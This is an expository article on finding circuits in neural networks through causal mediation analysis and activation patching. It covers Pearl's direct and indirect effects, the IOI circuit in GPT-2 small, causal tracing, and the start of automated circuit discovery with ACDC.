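# Finding circuits in neural networks by causal mediation analysis, and measuring circuit error

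## Causal mediation analysis and the network as a graph

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a specific, narrow behaviour. For example, given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 tends to continue with "Mary". A circuit for this behaviour would be the part of GPT-2 that makes "Mary" more likely than "John". *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the search for circuits as the leading task of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's inner computations to restate them as algorithms a person can follow.

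Researchers look for circuits with causal mediation analysis, a method that epidemiologists and statisticians developed to separate the effect a cause has through an intermediate variable from the effect it has by other routes. In a network, the cause is the input text, the effect is the model's output, and the intermediate variables, or mediators, are the network's components. Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test it by running it without the rest of the network. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. A small error means that the circuit reproduces the behaviour, but the full model may produce it in a different way. A good deal of the research since 2022 concerns this possibility.

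### The transformer as a graph

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model keeps a running vector for each token position, and researchers call these vectors the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add to it. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it gives weights to the tokens up to that point and adds a weighted mix of information from them. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a layer of simple units called neurons.

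In each layer of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of the model, twelve heads act side by side and one MLP block follows them. Let r be the stream as it enters the layer, h₁ to h₁₂ the heads, s the stream after the heads and r′ the stream as it leaves. Then:

s = r + h₁(r) + h₂(r) + … + h₁₂(r)

r′ = s + MLP(s)

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) writes a transformer layer in this form, with the model's rescaling steps included in the functions. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

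Both equations only add, so each component's input is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the components before it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore represents the model as a graph, with a node for each head and each MLP block, and an edge wherever one component's output forms part of another's input. Since every component's output stays in the stream, each node has an edge to every node downstream of it. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, but the paper reports 32,491 edges. We can reach this total by giving each head separate incoming edges for the queries and keys, which determine its attention weights, and for the values, which it copies. This gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output.

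Heads and MLP blocks are one choice of node among several. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys work that uses single neurons, groups of neurons, whole layers, or directions in a layer's activation space that don't line up with any single neuron. (An activation is the value a component outputs on a particular input.) For all of these choices, the paper treats the network's computation graph as a causal graph that leads from an input to a probability distribution over outputs, so every component between the two can serve as a mediator. The paper also points out that in the literature on causality, a mechanism is a causal chain from a cause to an effect, while interpretability research often uses the word more loosely to mean how the model does something.

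A circuit in such a graph is a set of edges, with the nodes they join, that connects the input to the logits. Hanna and colleagues, like most recent work, say it should also be the smallest such set that still behaves like the whole model on the task. In practice, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, researchers typically test only that a set of components suffices and don't claim to have found the smallest one.

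### Total, direct and indirect effects

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, addressed a common problem in epidemiology, which is to estimate how much of an exposure's effect on a disease passes through an intermediate condition. They showed that the usual method, adjusting statistically for the intermediate condition, can give a biased answer. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, formulated the problem in the way that interpretability researchers use. One of his examples is a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, so the pill may raise the risk directly while lowering it indirectly by preventing pregnancy. Comparing women who take the pill with women who do not gives only the sum of the two effects.

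Write X for the exposure, with 1 for "present" and 0 for the reference condition, M for the mediator and Y for the outcome. M(1) is the value the mediator takes when X is 1. The expression Y(1, M(0)) then stands for the outcome under exposure when the mediator has the value it would have had without exposure. In this notation Pearl's three quantities, each of which he averages over a population, are:

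total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when we switch the exposure on but hold the mediator at the value it had with the exposure off. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when we leave the exposure off but set the mediator to the value it would have with the exposure on.

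Suppose an additive system has m = 2x and y = 3m + 4x. When x changes from 0 to 1, m rises from 0 to 2 and y rises from 0 to 3·2 + 4·1 = 10, so the total effect is 10. Keeping x at 0 but setting m to 2 gives y = 6, which is the indirect effect through m. Setting x to 1 but keeping m at 0 gives y = 4, which is the direct effect. The indirect and direct effects add up to the total effect.

Pearl calls these direct and indirect effects "natural" because the mediator takes a value it would have taken if no one had set it directly. In a "controlled" direct effect, the experimenter sets the mediator to the same value for everyone. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, for which some patients take aspirin. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug on this patient is zero, because it is measured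 with aspirin kept at its level without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect at a fixed dose of aspirin is positive. The indirect effect has no controlled counterpart, because holding a variable constant blocks only the paths that run through it, and the direct link between X and Y has no variable on it to hold constant. For this reason, Pearl had written a year earlier that the concept of an indirect effect lacked operational meaning. His new definition avoids the problem by giving different parts of the system different values of X.

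The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems such as the one above, but not in general. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* cites an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein, and the two then attack the disease together. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the activated protein, and the indirect effect is zero because the protein does nothing without the drug, yet the treatment cures the disease. Causal statisticians attribute the discrepancy to interaction between exposure and mediator. Such interactions are common in transformers, which are far from linear.

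### Counterfactuals that one can run

These definitions are harder to apply in medicine than those of ordinary treatment effects, because Y(0, M(1)) combines two incompatible conditions. As Pearl observes, we can learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment only by treating that patient, who is then no longer untreated. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomized crossover trial, in which each subject undergoes both conditions in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. If exposure and mediator interact to cause the disease, even a trial that also randomizes an intervention to block the mediator's effect cannot separate them.

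Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, consider a trial in which people either continue or stop smoking. The mediator is high blood pressure after one month, and the outcome is a heart attack within three months. Without further assumptions, no randomized experiment on these three variables measures the natural direct effect of smoking. Pearl's causal model allows an estimate because it assumes more independence between the counterfactual quantities than rival models do. Robins and Richardson construct a case in which that extra assumption is false and Pearl's model gives the wrong direct effect. No experiment on the three variables would expose the mistake, because the model correctly predicts everything such an experiment could check.

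This difficulty almost disappears in a neural network, because a researcher can run the same model on the same text repeatedly and, with its random settings switched off, get the same result each time. To obtain Y(0, M(1)), one runs the model on input 1, saves the mediator's activation, then runs the model on input 0 with the mediator's activation replaced by the saved value. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) therefore treat a component's effect as exactly computable for any one input and any one alteration of it. They report that exact scores require two runs per edge per input, which comes to about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts. Generalizing from the tested prompts to all prompts of that kind still introduces sampling error.

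### Noising and denoising

For a network, the two conditions are a clean input, which is a prompt that calls for the behaviour, and a corrupted input, which is an altered prompt that removes or reverses what calls for it. Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another run and measures the change in output. We can patch activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, or from the corrupted run into the clean run.

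Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and save the activation of the chosen component.
2. Run the model on the clean input, overwrite the component's activation with the saved one, and let all later components compute as usual.
3. Subtract the resulting score from the score of the untouched clean run.

Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run:

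1. Run the model on the clean input and save the component's activation.
2. Run the model on the corrupted input and overwrite the component's activation with the saved one.
3. Subtract the score of the untouched corrupted run from the resulting score.

In the notation used for X and Y, with the clean input as 1 and the corrupted input as 0:

noising effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

denoising effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

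The score Y is very often the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the correct answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong answer. For the prompt about the store, it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits by the same amount, such as a general expectation that a person's name comes next, cancels out.

In the additive example, both effects are 6, because noising lowers y from 10 to 4 and denoising raises it from 0 to 6. In the example of the drug and the protein, the two effects differ. Taking the protein away from a treated patient undoes the cure, so the noising effect equals the total effect. Giving the activated protein to an untreated patient does nothing, so the denoising effect is zero. The difference between the noising and denoising effects is the interaction effect, the part of a component's measured effect that depends on what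 the rest of the network is doing.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. In their invented example, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted input, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words, since damage to any of them breaks the completion. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Its saved activation restores the answer because everything before it was clean in the original run, whereas patching the head still leaves the wrong word at the second position. Denoising alone would therefore miss the head, but noising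 alone would not show that the neuron's output is enough by itself.

The literature uses the name "natural indirect effect" for both the denoising effect and the noising effect. Pearl's definition keeps the exposure at its reference level, so it gives the denoising effect when the corrupted input is the reference. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the natural indirect effect with the exposure on, which corresponds to noising, and adds that it can also be defined with the exposure off. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) also uses the noising version. It gives Robins and Greenland's original name for that quantity, the total indirect effect, and credits Pearl with the same definition under the name "natural", but the formula in Pearl's paper is for the denoising effect.

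Papers on patching also use these terms inconsistently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the "natural indirect effect" and the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect", and note in a footnote that Pearl's usage differs. Méloux and colleagues also use "natural indirect effect" for noising, with the sign reversed, and call this Pearl's original formulation, which is correct only if the clean input is the reference. They add that earlier circuit-finding methods, including Hanna and colleagues', commonly measure restoration from the corrupted state, but Hanna and colleagues describe replacing a clean activation with a corrupted one. The terms "noising effect" and "denoising effect" are clearer because they show which run receives the patch.

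Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from 1 back to 0. The noising effect is that indirect effect with its sign reversed. So in any network, linear or not, a component's natural direct effect and noising effect add up to the total effect. The denoising effect can replace the noising effect in this sum only where there is no interaction.

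### Kinds of ablation and the choice of corrupted input

Ablation is the general term for replacing a component's activation so that it no longer carries information about the current input. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resample ablation sets it to its value from a run on another input, which is the same as noising when that input is the corrupted prompt. Optimal ablation sets it to a constant fitted to keep the drop in the model's performance as small as possible.

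Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend corrupted prompts because they let researchers control what the patch removes. When GPT-2 or a larger model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations also encode that the text is in English and that it states a fact about a location. Zeroing a component removes all of this information at once. A patch from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while a patch from an Italian version of the sentence changes the language but keeps the landmark.

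The same control also limits patching to detecting components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the pair is "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", components that process political leaders in general, or the fact that the answer is a country, behave the same in both runs and show no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda list half a dozen corruptions for the sentence about the store. Replacing the giver's name with one that has not appeared before tests for components that depend on a name being repeated. Swapping the roles of the two people keeps a repeated name and tests for components that track who receives the drink. A component can therefore have an effect under one corruption and none under the other, in the same model and on the same clean sentence.

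### Three tasks

In this line of research, a task consists of pairs of clean and corrupted inputs, plus a score. Three tasks that recur in the literature are indirect object identification (IOI, the task with Mary and John), Greater-Than, and subject–verb agreement. The pairs and scores below follow Hanna and colleagues' versions.

| Task | Clean input | Corrupted input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
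| IOI | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| Greater-Than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17 | Probability of the endings 42 to 99 minus probability of 00 to 41 |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | The key on the cabinet | Probability of verbs that agree with "keys" minus probability of those that do not |

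The corrupted inputs affect the score differently in each task. In IOI, the third name leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely, so the logit difference falls to around zero. In the agreement task, the singular noun changes the correct verb from "are" to "is", so the score should change sign. In Greater-Than, the start year 1701 makes almost any ending acceptable, and the model starts to assign probability to years before 1741.

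Hanna and colleagues chose tasks simple enough for GPT-2 small to perform, and used 1,000 sentences each for IOI and Greater-Than and 2,000 for agreement. Méloux and colleagues use the same three tasks but score agreement by logit difference and build its sentences with a different generator, so results for the same task can come from somewhat different data. In all three tasks, the behaviour is the model's choice of the next token, which is easy to score, but we can learn little from it about how circuits for longer answers would look.

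### Running a circuit on its own

Nobody can simply delete the part of a network outside a circuit, because the remaining components would then read a stream with most of its terms missing. Researchers fill the gaps by ablation instead. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean input and assemble the input of each component v from the outputs of all earlier components u:

input to v = sum over u of [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ]

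Here i is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise, z is the output of u in the current run, and z′ is its output on the corrupted input. The formula reproduces the clean run when every edge is in the circuit and the corrupted run when none is. The value z can differ from u's output in the clean run, because u may have received corrupted inputs through edges outside the circuit. Only the circuit's edges can carry the difference between the two prompts to the output.

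Pearl had defined the same operation in 2001 and called it a path-specific effect. One selects a set of arrows in the causal graph, gives each variable its current inputs along those arrows and its reference inputs along all others, and measures the total effect in the modified system. A circuit test is in this sense a mediation analysis in which a set of edges replaces the single mediator. Pearl warned that path-specific effects are much harder to estimate from data than ordinary direct and indirect effects, and gave an example of a three-step path whose effect cannot be determined from data even when the graph has no hidden common causes. In a transformer, one can compute the same quantity by running the model once on the corrupted input and once with the mixed inputs, then subtracting the results.

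## 2020–2022: From patching single components to the first language-model circuit

Before 2020, researchers mostly used probes to find out what a language model's activations encode. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used Pearl's direct and indirect effects to find out which components a model uses, with gender bias in GPT-2 as their test case.

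### Gender bias in GPT-2

In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" at a probability of 22.4% and with "he" at 3.1%. The score is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it, here 3.1/22.4 ≈ 0.14. When Vig and colleagues changed "nurse" to "man", the score rose to 31.5/2.4 ≈ 13.1. Such scores vary widely from sentence to sentence, so they defined the effect as a proportional change:

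total effect = 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron's activation to its value at that position when the word is "man". This is Pearl's indirect effect, with the nurse sentence as the reference condition. Because the nurse sentence also elicits the biased answer, it is the clean input in activation-patching terms, and the patch is noising. They built 2,873 such prompts from 17 templates and 169 professions.

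The experiments on attention heads used a different sort of prompt, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies the farmer. The intervention changed "she" to "he", and the mediator was a head's attention weights rather than its output.

The bias comes from training. On the profession prompts, the average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version, but only 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. In the trained GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads the selection procedure chose were in layers 4 and 5. About 4% of the neurons had as much effect as all the neurons together, and more than half of those were in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. These small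 sets could match the full sets partly because many of the other components reduced the effect.

Vig and colleagues also patched each component alone, added up the effects, and compared the sum with the effect of patching them all at once. For heads, the two differed by at most 11.3%. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the individual effects added up to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. They concluded that neurons amplify one another.

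Some of that gap may come from measuring effects with a ratio of two probabilities. The ratio is the exponential of a logit difference, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. If 100 neurons each raised the logit difference by 0.047, each would score about 0.048 alone and the sum would be 4.8, but together they would score about 109. But Vig and colleagues report that their findings held under other measures of bias. Whether or not the ratio explains some of the gap, adding up the scores of individual neurons does not give the effect of the whole set.

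### Interchange interventions

A patching score measures how much a component affects the output, but not what the component computes. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used patching to test a specific hypothesis about the computation. They call the patch an interchange intervention, and compare the network's output after the patch with the output a hypothesised algorithm would give after the same swap.

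"Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks" introduces its method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think the network adds x and y, stores the sum at a location L, and then adds z. We run it on (4, 5, 6), save the activation at L, and insert it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If L held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Either output would show that L matters, but only 12 fits the hypothesis. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if their outputs match after the same swap is made in both, for every pair of inputs and every intermediate variable.

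Geiger and colleagues tried this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Their sentences combine quantifiers and negation, as in "every baker eats no bread". A tree-shaped algorithm generated the correct labels by computing how each phrase in the first sentence relates to its counterpart in the second, then combining these relations. A version of the language model BERT trained on the task reached 88% accuracy on the hardest split, while a BiLSTM, an older type of network, reached 46%.

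They wanted to know whether BERT computes the same intermediate relations. For each step of the algorithm, they took 1,000 sentence pairs, swapped activations between all of them (a million ordered combinations), and looked for the largest subset of examples within which every swap had the predicted result. These subsets were sizeable for almost all the steps in BERT, but much smaller in the BiLSTM. The relation between the two object phrases fitted best at the position of an adjective in the fourth layer. Using probes, they found information about this relation at nearly every location they tried, but interchange interventions showed that the model used it at only a few.

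Successful swaps are stronger evidence about a computation than a high patching score, but this evidence holds only for the subset of inputs on which the swaps succeed. Geiger and colleagues tested each step separately, not the whole tree at once. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later also covered recursive interchange interventions, in which the inserted value itself comes from a run with an intervention.

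### Causal tracing and factual recall

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. They corrupted the input by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), rather than by writing a second prompt. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

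Over 1,000 facts that the model knew, the average probability of the right answer was 27.0% on clean prompts and 8.5% on noised ones. Restoring the residual stream at a single position and layer helped most in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is no surprise because the model reads its answer from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 percentage points, at layer 15. (The appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% around that layer, which would make the effect about 6.5 points.)

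Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of a single MLP block or attention layer had almost no effect. They had to restore ten adjacent layers together to see one. At the last subject token, the effect then peaked at 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention. They also restored a state in the residual stream while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, which left only the paths that bypass those blocks. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, so it must have passed through the MLP blocks above them. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead caused no such loss.

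From this, they proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they wrote new facts into a single MLP layer with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats one of the layer's weight matrices as a lookup table and changes it so that the vector for "Space Needle" retrieves, say, "Paris". On a standard set of test questions, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar causal pattern in the larger model GPT-J and used it to choose which layers to edit.

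Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used 652 facts that GPT-J knew to test whether edits work better at the layers where tracing indicates a fact is stored. At layer 6, the default layer for ROME, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

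When Hase and colleagues tested ROME, its success rate was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tested three other editing methods and varied the goal, for instance by erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noised prompt, which is nearly the same task as the tracing experiment.

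Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit at one layer can override the information from others. They don't conclude that the tracing results are wrong. Tracing shows where information passes when the model runs normally, which is a different question from where changing the weights would alter the answer.

### From single components to sets

These studies mostly score one location at a time while the rest of the network keeps running. We can rank components by these scores, but we can't tell from the ranking whether the top components could perform the task by themselves. If either of two components is enough for the task, noising one changes nothing, so both score zero. Denoising one at a time also gives both a score of zero when the task requires both, as with the drug and the protein. Vig and colleagues had patched groups of heads, and Meng and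 colleagues groups of layers, but neither team tried to run a group without the rest of the model or to trace how its members pass information to one another.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit for the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small and measured its error. They also showed how scoring components one at a time can mislead. When they disabled any one of the eleven MLP blocks after the first, the model still did well at the task, so a ranking by individual effect would have put each of these blocks near the bottom. When they disabled all eleven at once, the average logit difference between the correct and wrong names fell from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model's output now favored the wrong name on average.

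The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object ("Mary") a higher probability than the subject ("John") 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's average probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the same model and task, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if "Mary" is more probable than every other token, not just "John".

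Wang and colleagues corrupted their inputs by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurs twice and no name is the clear answer. To remove a head from the model, they used mean ablation, replacing the head's output with its average over these three-name sentences. They averaged separately for each template, so that the activation kept information about the sentence's grammar. Zero ablation had given them noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output.

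### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching measures everything a head does to the output, by whatever route. A head that acts only by redirecting another head can therefore look the same as one that writes the answer itself. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the effect of one head, the sender, on one particular receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, or the queries, keys or values of a later head. The method works as follows:

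1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on its three-name version, and save all activations.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with the sender's output from the three-name run. Hold every other head at its saved IOI output, but let the MLP blocks recompute. Save what the receiver would now get.
3. Run the IOI sentence once more, give the receiver the value saved in step 2, and let everything after it compute as usual.
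4. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched IOI run, and average over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through a third head, leaving only the direct route through the residual stream and the MLP blocks. Step 3 inserts a value from a run that already contained a patch, so path patching has the form of a recursive interchange intervention.

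Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. They first took the final residual stream as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, clearly lowered the logit difference when patched. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, both counted from zero.) These heads attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers.

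Next they looked for heads that direct the name movers' attention. A head's attention depends on a query from the position that receives information and keys from the positions it can read. "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before anything shows that she is the answer, so they expected the keys there to contain little information about the task and focused on the queries. Path patching into the queries identified four heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four together made the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". These are called S-inhibition heads because they normally keep the name movers' attention away from the subject.

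The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", but their output contains information about the position of the first. Wang and colleagues tested what the heads pass on by replacing their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference was 3.55 with the original outputs, 1.77 when only the name was wrong, −0.99 when only the position was wrong, and −3.16 when both were wrong. The heads therefore pass on both the name and the position, and the position affects the logit difference more.

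To find the source of the position signal, they patched into the values that the S-inhibition heads read at the second "John". Two of the four heads they found, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" back to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after the first "John". This makes them induction heads, a type already known from other work. When a token occurs for a second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time, usually to predict that the same token will follow again. This requires an earlier head to mark each position with the token before it. They found two such heads, 2.2 and 4.11, by another round of path patching, into the keys of the induction heads.

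### The 26 heads

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues count each head only at the token position where it acts, which makes the circuit 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

| Class | Heads | Role in the sentence about the store |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
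| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same position by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

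Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The negative name movers work against this. Wang and colleagues guess that the negative heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong, since confident mistakes greatly increase the training loss.

The evidence is stronger for some heads in the table than for others. Wang and colleagues examined the name movers' attention, outputs and weights. For the duplicate-token and induction heads, they looked mostly at attention patterns and left out further checks for lack of time. They describe heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns are less distinct, as "fuzzy". They also do not know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

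If the circuit works by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should make the model more likely to err. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name, "John", above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

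### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the 26 heads as a set by running the model with all the other heads ablated. They never ablated MLP blocks, so the circuit always included all twelve. M denotes the full model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference. M∖K is the model without a set of heads K, and C∖K is the circuit without them.

By their definition, a circuit is faithful if the gap between F(M) and F(C) is small. The gap was 0.46 and F(M) was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score. However, the paper's table on the effect of removing head 9.9 gives the full circuit's score as 2.62, which would be 74%. F is also an average over sentences, so a circuit can match the model's score without giving the same answers. Later researchers found that the IOI circuit matches the model poorly on sentences the model gets wrong.

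Completeness asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two separate circuits, either of which can produce the answer. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the explanation. To detect such cases, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the model and compared what was left:

incompleteness score = | F(C∖K) − F(M∖K) |

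This score should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit C. In the example, if K is all of C, removing K leaves nothing of C, but M still performs the task with its second circuit, so the score is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing K, the subset to remove. Random sets gave small gaps between the circuit's score and the model's, and so did whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. They then built sets one head at a time, adding at each step the head whose removal most changed the circuit's score, and kept the sets with the largest gaps. The worst gap was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, so the circuit is not complete by their own criterion. These sets mixed heads from several classes (one contained 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2), and Wang and colleagues could not say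 what the circuit was missing.

Minimality asks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing v as well makes a clear difference:

minimality score = | F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K) |

The set K is necessary because a head with a substitute appears useless until the substitute is also removed. Every head passed, but the standard was low. The smallest scores, for the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, were about 1% of the model's logit difference. The test also ignores the direction of the change. With 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing the third name mover, 9.6, raised the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11, and this increase counts as evidence for including the head.

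Finally, Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. The simpler circuit was more faithful than theirs, which had twice as many heads, with a gap to the full model of only 0.1. But it was much less complete. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the full model lost far less performance than the simpler circuit did. When they removed the sets they had built head by head, both circuits did about equally badly.

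## 2023–2025: Searching for circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, over several rounds of path patching, deciding after each round where to look next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe such work as three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a score that measures it. They decide how finely to divide the network, for example into heads and MLP blocks or into single neurons. Then they run patching experiments until they have removed as many components and connections as they can. Conmy and colleagues automated only this last step, so a person still has to set up the task and work out what each component in the circuit does.

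Researchers can't test every possible circuit. Each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small can be in the circuit or out of it, so the number of possible circuits has 9,781 digits. A fast algorithm that always finds the best circuit is also unlikely to exist. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the problem are intractable even for plain multi-layer perceptrons. Hanna and colleagues suspect the same of a narrower problem, in which every edge already has a score and the task is to find the best set of edges connecting the input to the logits. Researchers therefore use heuristics, which find a reasonably good circuit in a practical amount of time, though it may not be the best one.

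### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), starts with the whole network and removes edges. It decides which to remove by KL divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's output probabilities lie from the full model's. If the full model gives token t the probability p(t) and the circuit gives it q(t), then:

KL divergence = sum over t of p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

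The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold τ and put every edge of the network in the circuit.
2. Start at the output and take the edges that lead into it, one after another.
3. For each edge, replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted input. Run the circuit on all the prompts and compute the average KL divergence from the full model.
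4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Move to the next node towards the input and repeat steps 3 and 4 for its incoming edges, until no nodes are left.

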